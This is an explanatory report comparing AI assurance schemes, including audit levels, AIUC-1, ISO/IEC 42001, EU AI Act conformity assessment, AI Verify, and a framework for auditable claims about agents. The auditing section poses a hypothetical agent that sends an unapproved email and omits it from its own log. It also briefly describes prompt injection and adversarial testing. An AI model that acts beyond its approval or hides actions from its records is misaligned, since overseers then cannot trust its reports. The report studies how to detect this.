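*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) sets out how software should record work that people and AI agents share, such as a reviewer's changes to an agent's draft. It defines a Minimal level, a Recommended level that adds to it, and a Full level that is planned to open later. The protocol has 39 methods, which are operations that one program can ask another to perform. CHAP uses a different safeguard, which allows a supplier to claim a level only for methods it has implemented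 and run against the published tests. A claim that relies on a method the supplier has declared but not implemented is non-conformant.

CHAP requires a supplier to run a method before counting it, which addresses a common weakness in software checklists. A product could list a "pause agent" method in its documentation but accept the command without stopping anything, and an assessor who read only the documentation would pass it. Suppliers still check themselves under CHAP, because its levels are based on self-attestation.

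CHAP also softens the all-or-nothing rule. Nobody can claim Full yet, because Shahid and colleagues have not finished all the tests for it, but a supplier that meets its planned requirements can claim Recommended and list the additional methods in an addendum. The published requirements are less precise than the rule about methods. Recommended calls for "stronger validation" and "production-grade storage", and two assessors could easily disagree about either. Shahid and colleagues describe the current version as a draft that is not ready for the formal conformance claims a mature standard would support.

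### How deeply someone checked

The levels of KLM and CHAP are requirement tiers, in which a higher level demands more of the system. An assurance tier instead describes how thoroughly someone checked a claim. The best-known examples in computer security are the Common Criteria's assurance levels.

To check the invented item on approving payments above £500, an assessor in a hurry could read the policy and interview the manager responsible. A more thorough assessor would examine a sample of payment logs or watch payments as they happened. An assessor who suspected the company of forging its logs would need records that the company couldn't alter. The requirement is the same in each case, but the buyer has much better grounds for believing the last assessor.

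OWASP blurs this distinction by describing an AISVS level as the "depth of security assurance". Higher levels add controls, and the overview has no instruction to check the same control more thoroughly at Level 3 than at Level 1. The headings in ASVS 4.0.3 also mix the two ideas, since the Level 1 heading includes "automated", which refers to a way of checking.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable AI models. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it.

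| Level | Access | Trust in the company's statements | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outside queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Auditors take them largely at face value | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
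| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view of the internals, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Auditors rely mainly on direct evidence but assume the company isn't actively deceiving them | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, and broken policies in the areas they examine | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any decision | Auditors verify all material claims but assume the monitoring works | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Collusion between several parties, and compromised hardware |
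| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks on hardware and software, with unannounced inspections | Auditors assume the company may try to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

An AAL-1 audit typically lasts a few weeks to a few months. Auditors might report that, in three weeks of testing, they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a finding is weak reassurance, because some abilities appear only under more skilful testing than the auditors have time for. In an AAL-2 audit, which takes months, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

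A company can have a high assurance level and still be unsafe, because auditors could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are very poor. AALs reflect scope as well as depth. An AAL-1 audit concerns a particular system, and the higher levels cover more and more of the company, so anyone comparing two audits has to read the scope of each as well as the level. NIST already uses "AAL" for Authenticator Assurance Levels, which concern how securely people log in, so "AAL2" on a security questionnaire may have nothing to do with AI audits.

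Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that auditors could already work at AAL-1, and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in shared methods and in protecting trade secrets. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but the group is frank about what the lower levels miss.

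They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. To find a secret training run, auditors would need to account for a company's use of computing power, which is technically hard. AAL-3 also relies on cryptographic evidence of how the company trained its models. AAL-4 would extend these checks to the computer chips, and auditors would destroy some of them to look for tampering.

Giving auditors access is also difficult, because companies have good reasons to keep models and training data secret, and auditors need to run tests that the company can't watch or influence. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test an environment that protects both sides, but only on small systems that customers don't use. AAL-3 would also require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues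 thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but described both dates as uncertain and dependent on large investments starting soon.

Cost will also limit the use of higher levels. The paper estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. A small company selling a customer-service agent can't pay that, so it's more likely to declare its own conformance or buy a cheaper audit. Its buyer might have to choose between a self-declared Level 3 and a competitor's Level 1 that an auditor spent months examining. The Level 3 claim covers more safeguards, but the buyer has better reason to believe that the Level 1 safeguards are in place.

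### Controls taken over from a supplier

"Inheritance" also means counting a supplier's safeguards towards a company's own conformance, which is separate from a higher level including the requirements of a lower one. A company that builds an agent on another firm's AI model often can't check how that firm trained the model or who can copy it. If the model provider has already passed an assessment of those controls, the company may be able to use the result.

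HITRUST, which runs a security certification scheme, has sorted its AI requirements by how far customers can inherit them. Its *Shared responsibility for… AI?* lists four of the 44 requirements as fully inheritable, 21 as partially inheritable and 19 as not inheritable.

| Category | Who does the work | HITRUST's example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inheritable | The model's creator, the platform provider, or either | Restricting access to AI models |
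| Partially inheritable | The application company and the platform provider, each on its own part of the system | Logging the AI system's inputs and outputs |
| Not inheritable: sole duty | The application company | Designing the application so that people can intervene |
| Not inheritable: dual duty | Both companies, separately | Assigning roles and responsibilities for AI systems |
| Not inheritable: joint duty | Both companies, together | Agreeing on security requirements in a contract |

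HITRUST emphasises that customers will be able to inherit, at least partly, over half of the requirements. They can inherit only 9% fully, and even that may depend on how they built their system. For example, a company that trains a model further on its own data takes on duties that would otherwise belong to the model's creator.

Inheritance avoids a lot of repeated work. If 200 companies use the same model, one thorough assessment of the provider's access controls is better than 200 superficial ones. The provider can also show an assessor more than any customer can. But a mistake in that assessment affects all 200 claims. A buyer that spreads its work over three certified suppliers may still be relying on one control that all three inherit.

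Inheritance often fails where duties are divided between companies, especially for partially inheritable requirements. For logging, the platform provider might record every request to the model while the application company records what users type. If the agent also sends instructions to a payment service, each company may assume that the other logs them. Both can pass their own assessments, yet neither will have the record if a payment is disputed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies that build AI applications to document audit procedures for each provider's scope. A useful document would name the company that logs each individual action.

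A change in the upstream model can also undermine an inherited result. Suppose an agent passed its tests on one version of a model, and the provider then replaced that version with one that more readily follows instructions hidden in web pages. The application company has changed nothing, and its certificate is the same. The provider's certificate may also still be valid, since its access controls and procedures are the same, but the agent's test results no longer apply to the product customers use.

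Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certification should specify the model version and safety settings it depends on, and that a material change to either should suspend or downgrade it until someone has reviewed the change. Deciding which changes are material is difficult because providers update models often, the effects can be subtle, and the field has no agreed threshold. An application company can at least insist that its provider announce new versions in advance, and can rerun its most important tests on each one.

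HITRUST lets a company inherit a supplier's result only if the supplier takes part in HITRUST's inheritance programme and has the relevant requirements in an inheritable assessment. Certificates also expire at different times. If the supplier's certificate expires in March and the customer's in December, the supplier may still be protecting the model just as well in April, but the customer no longer has current evidence of it. A buyer who looked only at the customer's certificate would not notice that the supplier's had expired.

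In a cumulative scheme, a lapse like this can affect more than one item. A standard with levels would probably put restricting access to the model at Level 1, because it is a basic control. If the scheme required current evidence for every item, a company at Level 3 would lose its level entirely until the supplier renewed its certificate or the company found another way to check the control. The supplier's other customers would lose their levels on the same day.

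## How AI schemes turn a checklist into a certificate

AI schemes differ in what they assess, who makes the final decision, and what they issue. Some issue certificates that last one year, others issue certificates that last three, and some produce only a declaration or a test report.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Who decides | Main evidence | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that the supplier puts forward | An outside auditor judges conformance and AIUC issues the certificate | Attack tests, policies, code, settings and logs | 12 months, with new tests at least every three |
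| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | A certification body | Documents, records and interviews | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| EU AI Act, internal control | A high-risk AI system and its provider's quality management | The provider | Technical documentation | Until the provider substantially modifies the system |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same | An outside body that a national authority has designated | Technical documentation, data and tests | At most four or five years, depending on the system |
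| AI Verify (Singapore) | An AI system and the processes around it | Nobody awards a pass | Answers to a checklist, documents and technical tests | No set term |

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 and presents it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a service company's general controls, and many corporate customers ask for one. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* explains that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

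The standard has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Adversis' unofficial reference, *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*, puts the number of requirements at 51, while the software vendor Aguardic counts 49, probably because they used different versions. By Aguardic's count, all seven data and privacy requirements are mandatory, including one on preventing leaks between customers, but some of the nine security requirements are optional. A buyer who cares about an optional requirement has to ask whether the supplier met it.

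AIUC-1 certification takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer-service agent. The supplier first chooses the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products count as one, and which tools, data flows and uses to include. A bank, for example, could leave out the agent that moves money.

AIUC's staff then help the supplier fix whatever falls short. According to Schellman, the first audit firm to join the scheme, this work includes operational practices, policies and technical implementation. After the fixes, AIUC attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to find out whether it makes things up, obeys injected instructions, leaks data, misuses its tools or produces harmful text. Sensiba, another audit firm, says the tests use thousands of adversarial prompts, which is still a small sample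 of what users might type.

An outside firm does the final audit, reviewing the evidence and deciding whether the supplier conforms. AIUC issues the certificate. Schellman, one such firm, says it acts only as an assessor and doesn't advise the companies it audits.

The audit firms describe this last step differently. Sensiba stresses that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from BSI, the UK's national standards body and a seller of certification, offers an "Operational Controls Audit" of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. These may be the same work, since an operational control can be a setting in the code. But a buyer can't tell from the certificate how much code the auditor read, and would have to ask for the audit report.

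BSI also advertises on its page that three national bodies have accredited it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Those accreditations don't cover AIUC-1, for which AIUC itself accredits the auditors.

A certificate is valid for 12 months, but according to Fin, the supplier must have the agent tested at least every three months to keep it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. This is good advice for software that changes quickly, since a supplier that updates its agent every week would release about 13 versions between quarterly tests.

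Some items don't require a test. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains, where much depends on judgement. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes society items that a supplier can meet by either implementing guardrails or documenting them. This is sensible when, for example, the company that made the underlying model already blocks requests for help with weapons, because the supplier can document that protection instead of building a second one. However, an auditor who accepts the document has confirmed only that somebody described the protection.

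### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, helps suppliers meet it, tests their agents, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance that suppliers can buy once certified. Supporters and critics disagree about whether one company should do all this.

A good argument for letting AIUC run the tests is that attacking an agent takes specialist skill, and the UK government found that people who can audit AI are scarce. If AIUC does the testing, an ordinary audit firm can take part by checking evidence, which it already does well. The firm also didn't advise on repairs, so it has none of its own to defend. Since AIUC sees attacks on many agents, it can add a new kind of attack to its tests sooner than an international committee could revise a standard.

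AIUC's founders also argue that insurance gives the company a reason to certify honestly. AIUC bears some of the loss when an agent it certified and insured causes damage. Most certification bodies have much less money at stake when a certified product fails.

Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. An AIUC tester who finds a serious flaw may be finding fault with a colleague's advice, and a failed test delays the sale of both a certificate and an insurance policy. ISO/IEC's rules address the first problem by forbidding certification bodies to consult for the clients they certify. Under AIUC-1 the auditor is a separate firm, but it depends on AIUC for the test results and for its own accreditation. The supplier also chooses the auditor, which gives audit firms a reason to promise a fast, easy audit. Zeltser compares the arrangement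 with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

The founders' insurance argument has some force, but it depends on the amounts involved. Suppose AIUC would earn $50,000 by passing an agent with a known flaw, and the flaw would add two percentage points to the chance of a claim. If the claim would cost AIUC $1 million, the flaw costs it $20,000 on average, and passing the agent is still profitable. If the claim would cost $5 million, the average cost is $100,000, and AIUC would do better to insist on a repair.

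An insurer can also respond to a risky agent by charging a higher premium. AIUC therefore has a strong incentive to assess each agent's risk but a weaker one to refuse the certificate, and the buyer sees the certificate but not the premium. Insurance also gives AIUC no direct stake in harms that its policies exclude, or in agents whose suppliers take the certificate but decline the cover. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many agents fail and letting auditors repeat some of its tests.

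### ISO/IEC 42001

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, so the auditors don't attack the product as AIUC's testers do.

Before the audit, the company works out whether it provides, produces or uses AI, since its duties depend on its role. It then sets the scope, which can be the whole company or one department, and assesses the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, the development process and relations with suppliers. The company writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion.

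The standard's main clauses are mandatory, including the duties to assess risks and to write the Statement of Applicability. A company can leave out any of the 38 controls if it justifies the omission, so one certified company might apply all 38 and another only 25. Buyers can't tell from the certificate alone which controls apply, so they should ask for the statement as well.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes an audit with two stages. In Stage 1, auditors review the documents and the design of the management system. In Stage 2, they assess whether the system works in practice. For example, if a company requires a manager to approve every new version of its agent, auditors would read that rule in Stage 1. In Stage 2, they might pick six recent versions, ask for the approvals and interview the managers who gave them.

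If the auditors find a major failure, the company has to correct it before getting a certificate. For a minor failure, the certification body can accept a plan to fix it, so a newly certified company may still have faults. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return every year for a surveillance audit, which is usually shorter and covers part of the system, and they do a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

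Auditors also work to a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It adds AI-specific rules to the general ones for bodies that certify management systems, and covers what an audit team needs to know about AI and how long an audit should take. An auditor who knows information security but not machine learning could confirm that a company tests its models without noticing that it tests them on the training data. Certification bodies were issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before these rules existed, and a three-year certificate from early 2025 will run until 2028. Its holder can at least say whether the certification body has since met the new rules.

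Suprema, a South Korean company that makes face and fingerprint readers for doors, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2026. The certificate covers how the company governs its AI, including who is responsible for it and how it handles risk. A building manager choosing a face reader would also want to know how often it admits a stranger and whether it works equally well for people of all skin colours, but the certificate gives no figures for either. To compare readers, the manager would need test results for the particular models.

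For agents, Zeltser recommends looking for both certificates, since AIUC-1 concerns the agent and ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation that runs it.

BSI introduced certification schemes for AI products in October 2026. A product scheme can fill the gap in Suprema's case if its requirements include a limit on errors and the certificate names the model and software version. A certificate based only on the maker's documents would add much less.

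### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary, but the EU AI Act makes conformity assessment a legal condition for selling a high-risk AI system. The Act's requirements for these systems cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must also run a quality management system.

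Article 43 of the Act determines who does the assessment. Who that is depends mainly on whether the system has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring or credit scoring, or is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already has its own EU safety law listed in Annex I.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
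| The same systems in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other uses in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law | 2 August 2028 |

Under the Act, internal control means that the provider does the assessment itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring are consistent with that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

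The result is a self-declaration, although "conformity assessment" sounds like an outside check. The law doesn't require anyone outside the provider to examine a tool for sorting job applications before it is sold. An employer who buys a CE-marked one in 2028 could still reasonably suppose that a laboratory had examined it. Regulators can demand the documentation and impose penalties, but they would usually do this after people had started using the tool.

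A notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority, audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it runs its own. It can also demand access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed. BSI (2026), in slides on AI in regulated products, also lists verifying models and datasets among a notified body's tasks. The certificate can last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for the uses in Annex III. Under either route, a substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

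Each notified body can assess only the types of AI within its designation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, introduced a list of codes for these types. Systems that process images have one code, generative AI has another, and agentic AI comes under a code for emerging technologies. A body may therefore be authorised to assess an X-ray classifier but not an agent that books hospital appointments. Bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can assess AI in those products for now if that designation covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

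Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, the provider of a biometric system can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested to support a law. The European Commission's *Article 43* page summarises the exceptions, such as when the provider has applied the standards only in part. If the standards don't exist and the Commission has issued no common specifications, the provider has to go to a notified body. If a biometric system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

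The amended Act has a similar rule for regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer has this option only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system. In both cases, the lack of standards pushes companies towards outside assessment.

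### Why the dates moved

The standards are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The two organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Many countries were also slow to set up the authorities that would supervise the rules.

The Act's rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, and moved the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. They reasoned that complying without standards or guidance would cost companies much more. A company that claims in December 2026 to have "passed the AI Act's conformity assessment" for a high-risk system is therefore describing preparation for duties that don't yet apply.

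Some systems will remain outside the rules even after those dates. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. An employer could therefore buy two similar hiring tools in 2029, one assessed under the Act and the other exempt because its maker sold the first copy in November 2027. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

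This exemption also gives companies a reason not to change old designs. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, although providers may argue about which changes are significant.

### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for companies that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for all sectors and part of a larger set of standards.

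Under Article 40, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Publication by CEN and CENELEC is not enough. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, so that standard does give the presumption. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the citation to 14 October 2026. The Commission announced it five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

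On 23 July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition of EN 18286 and described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This was premature, because the citation was still 12 weeks away. It was also too broad, because a presumption covers only the legal requirements that a standard addresses. The European Commission explains that each cited standard comes with an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements. EN 18286 addresses the quality management system in Article 17, so a provider that follows it perfectly still has to show in some other way that its hiring tool is accurate, that its data are suitable and that a person can oversee the tool.

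The Act is unclear about whether the presumption covers Article 17. For high-risk systems, the main clause of Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The paragraph that lawmakers added to Article 40 in 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections. This suggests that they expected standards like EN 18286 to have the usual effect, and the Commission's citation supports this reading.

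If EN 18286 is cited, the presumption lets a provider show that it followed the standard instead of explaining to an authority why its own methods satisfy Article 17. The authority would then need grounds to conclude that the system still falls short. The presumption depends on following the standard, so the provider doesn't need a certificate. BSI's slides present certification against EN 18286 as one possible option, and a certificate could be useful evidence, but a provider using internal control can apply the standard and check the result itself.

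The Commission's request covered ten subjects, and by October 2026 only quality management had a cited standard. The others include risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If these standards remain unavailable in December 2027, and the Commission issues no common specifications, every provider of a high-risk biometric system will need a notified body. EN 18286 doesn't change this, because it doesn't cover the requirements for the AI system itself.

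The amended AI Act also treats a system as meeting its cybersecurity requirements if the system meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products.

Because these standards have legal consequences, it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more open. Companies that will have to meet the standards can take part in the committees that do much of the drafting. The companies bring useful technical knowledge, but they also benefit from checklist items that are easy to pass.

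The Commission hasn't cited ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can't use it in place of EN 18286 to obtain the presumption. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets an organisation set its own AI objectives and choose controls to suit them, whereas Article 17 prescribes what a provider's quality system has to contain, including a strategy for complying with the Act, testing procedures, monitoring after sale and a way to report serious incidents to the authorities. A company can also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its use of other firms' AI, and that certificate is little evidence of how it would build a high-risk system.

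A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse much of that work for EN 18286, since it will already have people responsible for AI, records of its risks and regular internal audits. It should treat the certificate as a starting point and compare its system with Article 17 clause by clause.

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no harmonised standard to follow. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission hadn't requested one by October 2026 and instead directs developers to a code of practice. Following the code can help a developer demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity. A company that signs the code and announces that its model "conforms to the AI Act" is claiming more than the code supports.

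### AI Verify

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with its own software. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it as a pilot in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. A company can run the software on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send its model or data to anyone else.

AI Verify shows how a vague principle can be turned into something a checker can examine. It starts with 11 principles, including transparency, fairness, robustness, and human agency and oversight. For each principle, it lists the outcomes a company should achieve, the processes that would help achieve them, and the evidence that would show the company carried out those processes. The company reports whether it has each process and explains its answer.

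Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications. For human oversight, the desired outcome might be that staff can correct a bad decision. The process could be a rule that a loan officer reviews every refusal above a certain amount, and the documentary evidence would be the written rule and the records of reviews. An outsider who later doubts the bank's answer can start with these documents, but they don't show whether the officers think carefully about each case or accept whatever the software recommends.

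For a few principles, the framework adds technical tests of the model. The original software tests fairness, robustness and explainability in models that classify things or predict numbers. A robustness test, for instance, slightly alters the inputs and measures how much the model's performance drops. Language models need different tests, and Singapore has since developed a separate tool, Project Moonshot, for them.

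The result of a fairness test depends heavily on the measure the company chooses. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans, and 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. A model that approves exactly those 130 people makes no mistakes, so it passes a test that compares the groups' error rates. But it fails a test that requires equal approval rates, because it approves 80% of one group and 50% of the other. The appropriate measure depends on the purpose of the loans and the reasons for the difference in repayment, so a reader needs to know which measure the bank chose and whether it chose before seeing the results.

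The AI Verify software produces a final report that combines the checklist answers with the test results. AI Verify sets no ethical threshold for systems to meet, and it doesn't guarantee that a tested system is free from risk or bias. A company can therefore complete the process with poor results, so "tested with AI Verify" is a more accurate description than "AI Verify certified". The company usually does the assessment itself, although it can ask an outside firm to check the work.

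An AI Verify report can still be more informative than a certificate. It could show that a model's error rate is 4% for one group and 9% for another, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't. The buyer would then have to decide whether the difference is acceptable. A large bank may have staff who can do that, but a small charity choosing software to screen grant applications may prefer a scheme with a set limit and a pass or fail result.

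## What makes a conformance claim auditable

A buyer who doubts a certificate or a self-declaration needs to know which records would show whether it is true. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) raised this question about AI developers in general. AI companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. The paper called for developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. It recommended ten ways to make such claims easier to check, from outside audits to secure computer chips.

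One of the ten was the audit trail, a traceable log of what a system did and possibly of how its makers designed and tested it. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose, and safety standards in industries such as nuclear power specify which trails a company must keep. AI had no such standards in 2020, so Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to write them and publish them for free.

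Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. But a company can log many events and still lack the record that would settle a particular claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) starts with the claim and then identifies the records needed to check it.

### Four elements and three verdicts

Zhao defines a claim about an AI agent as auditable when four things are specified: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and all four elements must be settled before the verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of them.

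The definition adapts a procedure accountants already use. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Before accepting an engagement, a practitioner must determine, among other things, whether the subject matter is appropriate, whether the criteria are suitable and available to the report's readers, and whether the necessary evidence can probably be obtained. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If these preconditions aren't met and the client can't fix the problem, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

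In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Zhao also requires the name of each record's writer. This matters more for agents than for most audit subjects, because an agent often writes the only record of its own conduct.

Zhao's rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that a genuine action within scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every such action and that each one conformed. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

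| What the evidence shows | Zhao's verdict | Conclusion under ISAE 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Supported | Unmodified |
| The claim is false | Contradicted | Adverse, or qualified if the problem is limited |
| Necessary evidence is missing | Undecidable | A disclaimer, a qualified conclusion or withdrawal |

The match is loose because accountants judge whether a statement is correct "in all material respects". If an agent sent 5,000 emails and one lacked approval, a practitioner might consider the lapse immaterial and give a clean conclusion. Under Zhao's rule, that one email would contradict the claim. The stricter rule suits claims that say "every" and must-satisfy items, where one failure is meant to be enough to rule out conformance. Zhao leaves materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence to professional practice.

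IAASB also allows limited assurance, in which the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the statement is wrong. A buyer could easily read "nothing came to our attention" as support for the statement. Under Zhao's rule, an auditor who finds no violation still has to show that one would have appeared in the records.

### One claim about email

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises legal documents and emails them to people. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". It doesn't specify the policy version, the period covered, the records or who writes them, so Zhao rewrites the claim.

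| Element | The rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: every external email with an attachment must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email |
| Actions and period | The agent's external emails with attachments, 1–31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log (the agent), the grant log (the authorization server) and the delivery log (the mail gateway) |
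| Decision rule | The three verdicts, using the delivery log to find the emails and the grant log to find the approvals |

The authorization server is software that issues permissions, called grants. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which computes a hash of each attachment. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so an auditor can use it to check whether the file that left the firm was the one a person approved.

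The rewritten claim is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. Few readers of the original would guess either limit. A firm that has its narrow claim audited should therefore publish that claim, rather than use the result to support the broad one.

Zhao then judges the claim under five states of evidence. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step. The claim is undecidable because the configuration shows what the agent could do but doesn't record what it sent in March. An auditor who ticks an approvals item after looking at a settings page has no better evidence.

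In State B, the three logs are consistent for an email of 4 March. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user named Alvarez had approved a grant for that recipient and attachment, and the gateway delivered the matching file four seconds later, so the email met the policy. To support the claim about March, the auditor would have to match all the other deliveries in the same way.

In State C, the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but lists no grant, and the authorization server's complete log has no grant that covers the email. The logs therefore contradict the claim about March. The confirmation shows only that someone using Alvarez's account clicked a button in the agent's interface. Under AIMS, an IETF draft on identity for AI agents, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".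 The verdict doesn't establish whether Alvarez wanted to send the email or who is legally responsible.

In state D, the agent's log again records no grant for an email, but the firm lost the authorization server's log for that hour while moving its storage. A person may have approved the email, so the auditor can't report a violation. The verdict on this email is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

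In State E, the agent's log carries a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. An auditor can't reach a verdict on the fourth email until another record shows who sent it. The firm could avoid this problem in future by having the gateway record which program sends each message.

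The email in State C is enough to contradict the whole claim, whatever the auditor later learns about the others.

### Two histories with the same records

Zhao proves that, under sound rules, some claims can't be supported no matter how much work the auditor does. A sound rule never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

An agent might send two emails in March, both with approval, or it might also send a third without approval and leave it out of its log. An auditor who has only the agent's log sees the same two entries in both cases. A rule has to give the same verdict on the same records, but "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it sent two. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", and a more skilful auditor could not improve on it using the same log.

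Zhao derives three conditions for support from this argument.

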